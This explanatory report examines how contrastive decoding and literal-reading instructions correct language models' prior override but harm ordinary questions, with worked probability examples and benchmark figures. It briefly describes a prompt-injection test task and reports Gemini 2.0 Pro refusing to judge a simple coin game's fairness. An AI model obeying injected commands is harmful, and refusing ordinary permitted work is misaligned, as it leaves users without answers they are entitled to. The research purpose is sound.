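# Overcorrection costs of methods that push language models toward the literal prompt

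## What do literal-prompt methods correct, and what is overcorrection?

Large language models sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one they received. In a common school problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same moment and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The gap closes at 130 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In an altered version, the cars drive in opposite directions, meaning away from each other, so they never meet, but the question still asks when they will. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the altered problem on o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, which failed it both in Chinese, the language of the test, and in English. The English wording is somewhat ambiguous, since two cars approaching each other also travel in opposite directions. The researchers therefore wrote a version in which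 the car in the east drives east and the car in the west drives west, and o1 failed that one too.

Another of their problems shows that such answers come from solving the ordinary version of a problem. A boat that makes 15 km/h in still water drifts downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current. How long does the return take? The boat drifts only 24 km, so the return at 12 km/h takes 2 hours. o1 added the boat's own speed to the current, calculated a distance of 144 km and answered 12 hours, which would be correct if the boat had traveled downstream under its own power.

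Prior override is a failure in which a model follows the expectations it learned in training instead of the wording of the prompt. Literal-prompt methods are decoding rules and prompt instructions that make a model follow the supplied text more closely. They correct some of these errors, but they can also cause overcorrection, which is harm on inputs where the model needed no correction.

### Why familiar text can outweigh the prompt

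A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Greedy decoding, the usual baseline in this research, always picks the most probable token. The prior is what the model would predict from its training alone, without the specific text in the prompt.

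An instruction can change a model's predictions without stopping it from producing a familiar ending. For example, a prompt might ask for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and then give the opening of the saying "Absence makes the heart grow fonder", without the last word. With invented numbers, the opening alone might give "fonder" a probability of 95% and "heavy" 0.01%, and adding the instruction might change these to 70% and 20%. "Heavy" would then be two thousand times as likely as before, but greedy decoding would still output "fonder" because it remains the most likely word.

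Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, give the extreme case a formal definition. They split the prompt into a task description T and data D, where D may include the part of the answer already on the page. The data induce a strong prior when the output distribution is nearly the same with the task description as without it:

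p(· | T, D) ≈ p(· | D)

Their default measure of closeness is total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The "heavy" example scores 0.25, a fairly mild case, yet the model still favors the familiar word. The pull toward familiar text can also grow as an answer gets longer. In September 2024, GPT-4o was asked for the numbers up to 30 without multiples of 13, and it left out 13 but included 26.

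### The strong-prior tasks, then and now

The name "strong prior" comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) put four of the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions, in this category. They argued that in each task, information from training conflicts with information in the prompt, and that larger models seemed to rely more on the training.

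| Task | Prompt | Correct answer | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains the typo "prios" | prios | priors |
| Memo Trap | Write a quotation ending in "heavy": "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 4 | 3 |
| Prompt Injection | Capitalize each sentence and obey no commands inside them; one sentence is a command to list the seven dwarfs | The same sentence, capitalized | A list of dwarfs |

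People find these tasks trivial, and human checkers agreed with the official answers on every example they sampled. On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the typo, while larger ones corrected it more often. On Memo Trap, most model series got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below chance. Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help, and it made the decline on Resisting Correction steeper in two series.

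Newer models do much better on the original tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reran three of the four tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can all write out their reasoning before answering. More reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, except that Sonnet 4 became less accurate on Memo Trap when extended reasoning was turned on.

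Recent models still show prior override. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which plain counting explains. Nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. Memory seems to be part of the cause, because the more closely models could recite a riddle from its opening words, the better they did on it and the worse they did on its altered version. Extended reasoning was off throughout, so the scores don't measure how the same models do with it on.

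Other tests show the same pull in different material. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a user who wants a car cleaned at a car wash 100 m away and asks whether to walk or drive. Six of seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model toward driving, while changes to the stated goal had smaller and less consistent effects. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) revisits the idea behind Redefine and finds that explicitly defining a word in the prompt does not remove the influence of its usual associations.

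Larger models now appear to do better on at least one such test. *CogBattery* (2026) includes a text version of the Stroop test, in which the subject names the colour of a word that spells a colour. When the word and its colour did not match, models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap between models and people was about 9 percentage points.

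The newest figures come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on easy questions in general. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The test does not use matched pairs of altered and unaltered questions, so it measures prior override only indirectly. Still, the results suggest that a literal-prompt method has fewer errors to correct in a leading model today than it had in 2023, while any harm it does on ordinary questions would be no smaller.

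### Two families of method

Contrastive decoding compares the model's next-token distributions with and without the context or task description, and favours the tokens that the added text makes more likely. Prompt instructions leave the decoding unchanged and tell the model to read the question literally or to expect a trap.

Douglas and colleagues use contrastive decoding. One of their prompts tells the model to view numbers as text and not to compute, then asks for the first digit of 23+63. The correct answer is 2, but a model that does the sum gets 86 and answers 8. The method also runs the prompt without the opening instruction to capture the model's habitual response, then subtracts some of that from the response to the full prompt. The contrast strength, α, sets how much is subtracted, and α = 0 changes nothing. Context-aware decoding (CAD) applies the same idea to a supplied passage,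 with one fixed α. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that CAD and three later variants, which adjust the contrast strength from token to token, share one mathematical form and the assumption that the passage is trustworthy.

Yan and colleagues tried an instruction from the other family. They told the model that the problem contained no mistakes and added, "please strictly follow the literal meaning of the problem". They worried that a model might mistake an alteration to the problem for a typo and solve what the user probably meant. The instruction rules out that reading, but it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Yet the priors that lead a model to correct typos are usually useful. A model needs one to see that "prios" in a hurried email means "priors", and an instruction to take every word literally works against that skill too.

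Both families can score very well on altered inputs. Douglas and colleagues tested eleven models on four tasks and improved results in 41 of the 44 model-task combinations, with a median gain of 40 percentage points. But in all four tasks the familiar response conflicts with the instruction, so a method that simply avoided familiar answers would also do well on many of the items. Even on such tasks, *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* cautions that an intervention can lower the familiar answer's score but lower the correct answer's score even more.

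### What counts as overcorrection

To detect the harm, a test must include inputs for which the familiar answer is right and run them with and without the method. The simplest such test uses the two cars.

| | Method off | Method on |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input: the cars drive apart | "2.3 hours" (prior override) | "They never meet" (successful correction) |
| Unaltered input: the cars drive toward each other | "2.3 hours" (correct) | "They never meet", or a complaint about the wording (overcorrection) |

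The cells show only typical outcomes. Often a method changes nothing, and models answer some altered inputs correctly without help. If a method makes one of those correct answers wrong, that is also overcorrection.

The bottom row matters because ordinary questions are surely far more common than altered ones in everyday use. If 10 questions in 1,000 are altered, a method that corrects 6 of those answers but spoils 3% of the other 990 breaks about 30 answers to fix 6. On a test made up only of altered questions, the same method would show a gain of 60 percentage points.

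The damage takes five main forms:

1. The model treats an ordinary question as a trick. Under the literal-reading instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro refused to judge whether a simple coin game was fair, on the ground that the problem had not defined "fair".
2. The model reports an alteration that is not there, for instance a changed word in a quotation that is in fact accurate.
3. The model ignores useful knowledge. If a retrieved passage gives the wrong date and the model knew the right one, a method that trusts the passage pushes the answer toward the error.
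4. The prose gets worse. Jiang and colleagues show mathematically that pushing past the model's ordinary response to the context can make an answer run on too long or stop too early, and Douglas and colleagues warn that too large an α amplifies noise in the model's probabilities.
5. The answer takes more computation. Contrastive decoding of this kind needs two queries to the model where ordinary decoding needs one. An instruction costs a few extra tokens, plus any longer answer it provokes.

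Ignored knowledge fits the table less neatly than the other entries. The passage departs from what the model learned, as an altered input does, but here the passage is wrong. Whether following it counts as harm depends on the task. It does when the user asks for a fact, but not when the user wants a summary, which should report the document's claims faithfully, including its errors.

### Errors the model already made

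A method does not necessarily cause the errors that appear when it is in use. In the riddle experiment, the prompt asked only for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, yet the models applied trick reasoning to 49.7% of the altered riddles, which contained no trick. These errors look like the first cost on the list, but they have the opposite cause. The trick answer was the familiar one, so these responses were prior overrides. They were not false alarms, because a false alarm treats an unaltered input as altered, flawed or a trick, and these riddles had been altered. If the researchers had added a warning about traps and trick reasoning had risen to 60%, the warning would account for about ten points and the models' own habits for the rest.

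The same subtraction applies to ordinary questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 82% on Yan and colleagues' unaltered problems without the literal-reading instruction and 44% with it, so the instruction lowered the score by 38 points. The 18 points it missed without the instruction are the model's own errors. The 38-point drop is a net figure. If a method spoils ten correct answers and repairs four wrong ones, the net loss is six, and finding all ten spoiled answers requires comparing results question by question.

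## How can contrastive decoding turn a right answer into a wrong one?

Contrastive decoding can make a model answer wrongly even when it would otherwise answer correctly with or without the supplied text. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model which actor played Dumbledore in the Harry Potter films after the first one died. The model correctly answered Michael Gambon, both without any supplied text and after reading a passage that named Gambon as the successor. With contrastive decoding (CAD) and the same passage, it answered Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

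Ordinary decoding produced the right answer from the same passage, so the error comes from how contrastive decoding combines two sets of probabilities.

### One rule for two pairs of prompts

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han et al., 2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD) for cases where a model's answer contradicts the document it was given. For example, a document lists three World Cup wins for Argentina, but LLaMA still answers "Two" when asked how many there were.

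At each step, the run with the passage gives a distribution p_ctx, and the run without it gives p_pri, the prior. Both runs include the question and the answer written so far. CAD then gives each possible next token y the score

p_ctx(y) · (p_ctx(y) / p_pri(y))^α

and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The ratio in brackets measures how much the passage raised or lowered the token's probability. If the passage makes "Three" four times as likely, α = 1 multiplies its probability by four again.

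Prior-aware decoding, the method of Douglas and colleagues, works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

L_O + α(L_O − L_W)

In one task, the model must write out the alphabet but skip the letter D. L_O comes from the full prompt, which contains that instruction and the output so far, "A B C". L_W comes from "A B C" alone, after which D is the obvious next letter.

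The two formulas describe the same operation. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit, so multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits. The logarithm of the CAD score is (1 + α) log p_ctx − α log p_pri. This matches the prior-aware formula except for a constant that is the same for every token and therefore cannot change their order. The methods differ only in what the second run leaves out:

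| Method | First run (p_ctx) | Second run (p_pri) |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | Passage and question | Question |
| Prior-aware decoding | "Skip the letter D" and "A B C" | "A B C" |

Shi and colleagues had already applied CAD to instructions as well as passages. On Memo Trap, they used the instruction to end a quotation with the word "early" as the context and "Better late than" as the query.

### A rescued answer and a spoiled one

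Invented numbers for the alphabet task show how the rule corrects prior override. Suppose that after "A B C" alone, the model gives D a probability of 0.80 and E a probability of 0.10. Adding the instruction to skip D changes these to 0.50 and 0.40. E is now the right answer, but greedy decoding still writes D. At α = 1, the scores are:

- E: 0.40 × (0.40 / 0.10) = 1.60
- D: 0.50 × (0.50 / 0.80) = 0.31

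E is favored by about five to one. Real models also improved on tasks of this kind. Douglas and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B's average probability of a correct completion rose from 20.9% to 35.7% at α = 1 and to 42.2% at α = 2.

Now take an ordinary request to list the days of the week without skipping any. The output so far is "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". From those words alone, suppose the model gives Thursday 0.90 and Friday 0.05. The instruction mentions skipping, and suppose this lifts Friday to 0.25 and lowers Thursday to 0.70. Both runs favor Thursday by a wide margin, and greedy decoding writes it. At α = 1, the scores are:

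- Thursday: 0.70 × (0.70 / 0.90) = 0.54
- Friday: 0.25 × (0.25 / 0.05) = 1.25

Contrastive decoding outputs Friday because the instruction made it five times as likely. The method favors that increase even though Friday was still much less likely than Thursday.

The Dumbledore error must have followed the same pattern if the answers began with the actors' names. Greedy decoding chose "Michael" both with and without the passage, while CAD chose "Richard". Under the formula, this can happen only if the passage narrowed Michael's lead over Richard. It may have done so because it refers to the first Dumbledore actor.

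### Interpolation and extrapolation

Jiang and colleagues place both outcomes on a single scale. Multiplying out the CAD score gives p_ctx^(1+α) · p_pri^(−α). With τ = 1 + α, this becomes

p_pri(y)^(1−τ) · p_ctx(y)^τ

which they call the power family. At τ = 0 the formula returns the prior, and at τ = 1 it returns ordinary decoding with the full prompt. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate, meaning that they blend the two distributions. Values above 1 extrapolate, meaning that they continue past the full-prompt distribution in the direction away from the prior. Every positive α is therefore an extrapolation.

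The table gives the odds of the right token against the wrong one in the two examples. Odds above 1 favor the right token.

| τ | α | Setting | Alphabet (E against D) | Weekdays (Thursday against Friday) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | Prior alone | 0.13 | 18 |
| 0.5 | | Interpolation | 0.32 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0 | Ordinary decoding | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Extrapolation | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 | Extrapolation | 5.1 | 0.44 |
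| 3 | 2 | Extrapolation | 33 | 0.07 |

Interpolation keeps the odds between those of the two runs, so it can't reverse a preference that both runs share. Extrapolation has no such limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that it solves a particular optimization problem: find the distribution q that minimizes

D(q ‖ p_ctx) − η · D(q ‖ p_pri)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and τ = 1/(1 − η). The first term keeps the output close to the full-prompt distribution. The second rewards distance from the prior, with a weight η of one half at α = 1 and two thirds at α = 2. The reward is the same whether the prior was wrong, as in the alphabet task, or right, as with the weekdays.

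Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* why extrapolating from a real trend can still go wrong. They studied the original form of contrastive decoding, which compares a large model with a small one instead of comparing two prompts. They proved that if a token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, the method gives the predictions of a much larger, hypothetical model. For models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, a setting equivalent to α = 1 would correspond to a model with about 680 billion.

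The straight-line assumption works poorly for easy answers. In an example of what Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness", the clues in a question point to bees, and both models favor that answer. Only the large model also gives some probability to "invertebrates", so the probability of that answer rises more steeply with model size, and the extrapolation ranks it first. The weekday example has the same problem. The probability of Friday rose from 0.05 to 0.25 when the model read the instruction, but nothing suggests that a better reading of the instruction would raise it further.

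### The reversal threshold

The point at which the answer flips follows from the log-odds of two tokens, the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Let ℓ_pri be the log-odds of the right token against the wrong one under the prior, and ℓ_ctx the same quantity under the full prompt. Positive values favor the right token. In the power family, the log-odds are

ℓ(τ) = (1 − τ) · ℓ_pri + τ · ℓ_ctx

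This is a straight line in τ. Setting it to zero gives the reversal threshold:

τ* = ℓ_pri / (ℓ_pri − ℓ_ctx)

The corresponding contrast strength α is τ* − 1. For the weekdays, ℓ_pri = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and ℓ_ctx = ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03. The threshold is 2.89/1.86 = 1.55, so the answer flips from right to wrong at α ≈ 0.55. For the alphabet, the log-odds are −2.08 and −0.22, the threshold is 1.12, and the answer flips from wrong to right at α ≈ 0.12.

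In each case, one token leads in both runs, the added text narrows its lead, and a large enough α reverses the order. The formula boosts whichever token gained from the added text, regardless of which token is correct. The reversal therefore corrects the answer if the leading token was wrong, but introduces an error if it was right.

Jiang and colleagues prove that when both runs favor the right token, it stays ahead for every τ from 0 to 1. Their guarantee does not extend above 1, where the outcome depends on how the added text changed the token's lead over each rival. If the text widened the lead, extrapolation widens it further and that rival never overtakes. If the text narrowed the lead, some α will reverse it.

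A more confident prior can make a correct answer easier to overturn. Suppose the full-prompt probabilities for Thursday and Friday stay at 0.70 and 0.25, but the prior gives them 0.98 and 0.01. The answer now flips at an α of about 0.29 instead of 0.55. With a less confident prior of 0.75 and 0.20, it flips only at about 3.5. The more the full prompt reduces Thursday's lead from its level under the prior, the smaller the α at which extrapolation eliminates the rest.

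Shi and colleagues note that if the context has no effect on the distribution, no value of α changes the output. But a passage can shift the probabilities without adding useful information. In Tao and Agrawal's experiments, the prompt with the passage also includes an instruction to answer using only the references above, which the shorter prompt lacks. The contrast therefore amplifies the effects of both the instruction and the passage. Similarly, the alphabet prompt includes requests for upper-case letters and a missing D, and prior-aware decoding amplifies both.

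Each competing token has its own threshold, so suppressing the familiar answer does not guarantee the right one. Tao and Agrawal describe a model asked who voiced the T. rex in *The Good Dinosaur*. Without a passage, it wrongly answered Arlen Ness. Given a passage about Sam Elliott, it correctly answered Sam Elliott with ordinary decoding but answered Woody Harrelson with CAD. The passage had already been enough to correct the model's prior, and the contrast then promoted a third name.

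A single flip can also affect the rest of the answer, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next step. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in models that describe images. All five contrastive methods it examined led to descriptions with more adjectives, numbers and similar detail. In a separate test, a model was given either a neutral opening or a more descriptive one that mentioned no additional objects. The share of continuations with an invented object was 20% after the neutral opening and about 32% after the descriptive one. A change in wording that looks harmless can therefore lead to a factual error later. The same algebra, applied to the token that ends an answer, causes the distorted answer lengths mentioned earlier.

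### Amplified noise

The reversal threshold is calculated as if the model's probabilities were exact, but logits contain errors unrelated to the question. For instance, a slight change in formatting may favor one name over another. Contrastive decoding multiplies the first run's logits by 1 + α and the second run's by α, along with the errors in each.

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, calculated the effect for contrastive decoding with a strong and a weak model. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the variance of the combined error is

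(1 + α)² ε² + α² k² ε²

where ε is the standard deviation of the strong model's errors and k is how many times larger the weak model's errors are. The algebra also holds for one model with two prompts, where k = 1 is a reasonable starting point. The variance is then 2.5 times that of ordinary decoding at α = 0.5, 5 times at α = 1 and 13 times at α = 2.

This matters most when the added text has no bearing on the answer. Suppose the right token's true lead over a rival is 1.0 in logits, and the error in that lead has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, ordinary decoding picks the wrong token about 2% of the time. Contrast at α = 1 leaves the true lead at 1.0, because the text added no information, but raises the standard deviation to about 1.1. Decoding then picks the wrong token about 19% of the time.

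Errors that the two runs share cancel in the subtraction. If the errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2α(1 + α)(1 − ρ). At α = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the factor is only 1.4, and the wrong token in the example outscores the right one about 5% of the time. Two prompts to the same model probably share many errors, so the fivefold figure is likely too high for CAD. But that assumption becomes less safe as the prompts differ more.

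Experiments on other kinds of contrast fit this account. Tao and colleagues took a fine-tuned model (one with extra training on a particular task) and contrasted an improved version of it with several weaker ones. The results were best when the weaker model was a close relative. When it was the original model from before fine-tuning, the output was often worse than what the fine-tuned model produced without contrast, especially in mathematics.

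*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested a version of contrastive decoding that subtracts an intermediate layer's predictions from the final layer's. It used 200 questions that the model had confidently answered wrong and 200 that it had confidently answered right. In one Mistral-7B setting, with α = 0.5, the method corrected 7 wrong answers but made 23 right ones wrong. None of the 24 settings produced a meaningful net gain, and in one test on Qwen-8B only 1% of the right answers stayed right. The paper attributes the losses to noise, arguing that the intermediate layers hold little information about obscure facts, so subtracting their predictions does not usefully correct errors. The same mechanism applies to CAD, although the size of the losses cannot be assumed to match because CAD uses a different contrast.

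### Why nobody can set the best α in advance

Douglas and colleagues derive an ideal contrast strength, α, from a simple model of prior override. They assume that the full-prompt distribution is a weighted product of a correct distribution, with weight γ, and a habitual one, with weight 1 − γ. Setting α to (1 − γ)/γ then recovers the correct distribution exactly. This ideal value is 1 if the two distributions have equal weight, 0.25 if the correct one has weight 0.8, and 0 if the habitual one has no weight. But γ is unknown before the model answers, and any α above the ideal value overcorrects.

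No single α works for every question. An α of 0.3 would correct the alphabet answer and leave the weekday answer unchanged. But suppose that on another question, the prompt raises the right token's probability from 0.05 to 0.15 and lowers its rival's from 0.90 to 0.80. Correcting that answer takes an α of about 1.4, well above the value at which Friday overtakes Thursday in the weekday question.

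Researchers choose α by testing values on a set of questions, so the choice depends on what the set contains. Shi and colleagues found that α = 0.5 helped on all three datasets where they varied it, while higher values helped more when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge. They used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for those conflicts. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADACAD* that each question, and even each step of a longer answer, may need its own value, so their method recalculates α at each step.

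The best value of α also varies between models on the same task. One of Douglas and colleagues' tasks asks for a sequence that alternates between A and B but ends in anything except B. Mistral 7B's rate of correct completions rose from 3.4% at α = 0 to 19.9% at 1 and 34.5% at 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's rates at the same three settings were 28.5%, 29.4% and 24.4%. The instruction had already changed that model's predictions a great deal, which suggests there was less of a prior to correct.

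Chen and colleagues measured how much the direction of the contrast matters. They showed the image-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B 2,000 photographs and asked it to pick which one of five objects was present in each. It scored 71.1% without contrast. They then applied four contrastive methods, each of which gives the second run a different input. For each question, they checked whether the contrast moved the logits toward the correct object. This shift is the same difference in log-odds that sets the reversal threshold.

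| Method | Second run | Contrast favored the correct object | Wrong to right (α = 1) | Right to wrong (α = 1) | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Distorted image | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | Disruptive instruction | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | Altered internal image data | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | Altered internal image data | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

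Raising α multiplies every shift without changing its direction. ICD and AvisC nearly always pushed toward the correct object, so raising α helped. SID corrected the most answers at α = 1 but also turned 81 right answers wrong, and tripling α lowered its accuracy by more than 4 points. Signs of this drop were visible at α = 1 in the count of newly wrong answers but not in accuracy, where SID was well ahead of ICD.

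### The plausibility constraint

Without a limit, a large α can promote absurd tokens. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that as contrast strength grows toward infinity, the method picks the token with the largest probability ratio between the two runs, however unlikely that token is. Very rare tokens can have enormous ratios. If a word's probability rises from one in a billion under the prior to one in ten thousand under the full prompt, its score at α = 1 is 10, which is higher than the scores of both Thursday and Friday.

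The usual protection comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, who compared a large model with a small one. In one of their examples, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of about 3 in a billion under the large model, yet it had the highest ratio of all. Their plausibility constraint removes such tokens before the comparison. It keeps a token y only if

p(y) ≥ c · max p

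where p is the large model's distribution, max p is the probability of its top token, and c is a cut-off that they set at 0.1. With two prompts, p_ctx takes the place of the large model. A token must then be at least a tenth as likely as the favorite to stay in the running.

The constraint also protects some obvious answers. After "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models gave the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its ratio was close to 1 and many bad continuations had higher ratios. But because "orn" is so probable, every other token falls below the cut-off, leaving it as the only candidate.

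The cut-off does not protect a right answer that has a plausible rival. In the weekday example, the cut-off is 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07. Friday has a full-prompt probability of 0.25, so it passes the cut-off and wins. Chang and colleagues likewise conclude that filters of this kind reduce obvious blindness without eliminating it, and that a strict filter leaves too little variety in the output.

The filter can also make the contrast seem more effective than it is. When Chen and colleagues turned the filter on for four image methods, all four produced fewer invented objects, although the contrast was unchanged. A benchmark gain with the filter on may therefore come partly from removing unlikely tokens, which ordinary decoding could do without a second run of the model.

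A higher cut-off would keep Thursday as the answer, since c = 0.36 excludes Friday. But it can also block corrections, because contrastive decoding corrects an answer by promoting a token that the full prompt ranks below the most likely one. In the earlier "Absence makes the heart grow" example, "heavy" had a probability of 20% with the instruction, and "fonder" had 70%. At the usual cut-off, an α of about 0.16 is enough to make "heavy" the answer, but a cut-off of 0.36 removes it before the contrast is applied.

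## How much accuracy is lost when context and prior knowledge agree?

Context-aware decoding (CAD) can more than halve a model's accuracy on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama3-8B trivia questions along with passages containing the answers. The model answered 85.70% correctly with greedy decoding and 40.20% with CAD at a contrast strength of α = 1. But on a dataset where every passage contradicted the real answer, and answers were scored as correct if they followed the passage, CAD raised the score from 47.81% to 77.94%.

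### The AdaCAD study

Wang and colleagues ran these tests to compare CAD with their own method, AdaCAD. They used four base models, which have no extra training in following instructions: Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and Mistral-7B. They gave the models questions from six datasets and scored the answers by exact match with a reference answer. Four datasets came with gold contexts (passages already matched to the questions). For PopQA, they retrieved passages from Wikipedia and kept the questions whose passage contained the answer. For TabMWP, the context was a table.

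They ran CAD at α = 1, a value tuned on the conflict dataset, NQ-SWAP. They then tuned α separately for each of the other five datasets. The table gives the accuracy of base Llama3-8B in percent, with the tuned α in brackets.

| Dataset | Questions | Greedy decoding | CAD, α = 1 | CAD, tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-SWAP | Google searches, with a false answer swapped into the passage | 47.81 | 77.94 | |
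| Natural Questions (NQ) | Google searches | 44.63 | 35.96 | 44.35 (0.25) |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 85.70 | 40.20 | 79.60 (0.25) |
| PopQA | Facts about obscure subjects | 80.51 | 74.27 | 78.19 (0.25) |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 51.42 | 39.53 | 46.81 (0.50) |
| TabMWP | Math problems about a table | 52.20 | 26.60 | 46.90 (0.50) |

At α = 1, CAD lost an average of 19.6 points on the five ordinary datasets. The average loss was 9.1 points for Llama2-13B, 18.0 for Llama3-70B and 27.6 for Mistral-7B. Tuning cut Llama3-8B's average loss to 3.7 points, but CAD still scored below greedy decoding on all five datasets.

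Context and prior knowledge do not always agree in these datasets. Some passages in the ordinary sets contradict what a model learned, and the TabMWP problems cannot be solved without the table. CAD's second run lacks the table, so CAD pushes the output away from guessed numbers that carry little information about the problem.

### A dataset built for agreement

To isolate the effect of agreement, Wang and colleagues built NQ-SYNTH. They put 500 questions to Llama3-70B without any passage, then edited each question's passage to contain the model's answer. For example, the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes, but the model answered 22, so the edited passage also gave 22, and 22 counted as correct. In NQ-SWAP, the passage for the same question gave 10, and 10 counted as correct. Both scores therefore measure agreement with the passage, whether or not the passage is true.

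On NQ-SYNTH, CAD lowered Llama3-70B's accuracy from 88.2% to 64.0%, although the passage gave the same answer as the model's own. On NQ-SWAP, where the two conflict, it raised accuracy from 51.6% to 79.6%. If half of all questions involve a conflict, CAD appears slightly better than greedy decoding, averaging 71.8% against 69.9%. It breaks even when about 46% of questions involve one. If only 10% did, CAD would lower overall accuracy by about 19 points.

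CAD reorders the most likely tokens about as much when context and prior knowledge agree as when they conflict. In principle, agreement should make CAD harmless, because the contrast does nothing when the passage leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the order of the 20 most likely tokens at each step before and after CAD. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, was 0.56 with conflict and 0.57 without. Reordering the lower-ranked tokens would not change a greedy answer, but the 24-point loss on NQ-SYNTH shows that CAD often did change the answer.

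### Why the size of the loss varies

Some of the lost answers drift off the question rather than state a wrong fact. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, Llama3-70B with CAD described two people who had climbed its stairs. Jiang and colleagues attribute many of base Llama3-8B's errors to answers that start correctly and then run on, which exact-match scoring can mark as wrong. In their test of that model, CAD lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 54.40% to 18.55%.

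Instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests, lost much less accuracy. CAD lowered accuracy on the five ordinary datasets by an average of 2.0 points for the tuned versions of Wang and colleagues' four models, compared with 18.6 points for the base versions. On TriviaQA, the tuned Llama3-8B fell from 64.00% to 52.30%, while the tuned Llama2-13B gained 5 points. Instruction tuning may help because it teaches a model to give a short answer and stop, but Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

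Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, reran CAD at α = 1 and found that most of the accuracy loss on TriviaQA and TabMWP disappeared. With CAD, the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B rose from 80.30% to 81.20% on TriviaQA and from 47.40% to 48.90% on TabMWP. The Mistral-7B results are harder to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues. Mistral-7B rose from 72.10% to 72.50% on TriviaQA in the rerun, whereas base Mistral-7B fell from 80.40% to 24.20% in the earlier study. Differences in prompts, scoring or question samples may explain the gap. Even in the rerun, Mistral-7B lost 13 points on Natural Questions.

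The 45-point loss on TriviaQA is therefore extreme, and a typical loss for an instruction-tuned model is probably a few points. The evidence comes mostly from open models released in 2023 and 2024. These methods need a model's token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold.

### COIECD: contrast only where there seems to be a conflict

One way to limit the damage is to apply the contrast only when the passage and the model's knowledge seem to disagree. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, introduced COIECD, which makes this decision token by token:

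1. It measures how surprising each possible next token is with the passage present, as −log p_ctx(y).
2. It subtracts the entropy of the prior, which is the average surprise to expect at that point without the passage. The idea is that a passage the model agrees with should not shift this value much.
3. It normalizes the results so that they add up to 1, and labels tokens outside a certain band as conflicting. In the main setting, the band runs from four times the smallest value to a quarter of the largest. If only one token falls below the band, the method removes the lower limit, because a single clear favorite suggests that there is no conflict.
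4. It gives conflicting tokens their CAD score. The others get log p_pri + α(log p_ctx − log p_pri). At α = 1, the prior cancels out and leaves ordinary decoding with the passage.

Yuan and colleagues tested COIECD on real questions, which they sorted by whether the passage conflicted with the model's knowledge. The table gives Llama2-13B's accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Questions | Greedy decoding | CAD | COIECD |
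|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 38.45 | 40.53 | 39.88 |
| Non-conflicting | 73.05 | 67.50 | 72.37 |
| All | 46.48 | 46.79 | 47.42 |

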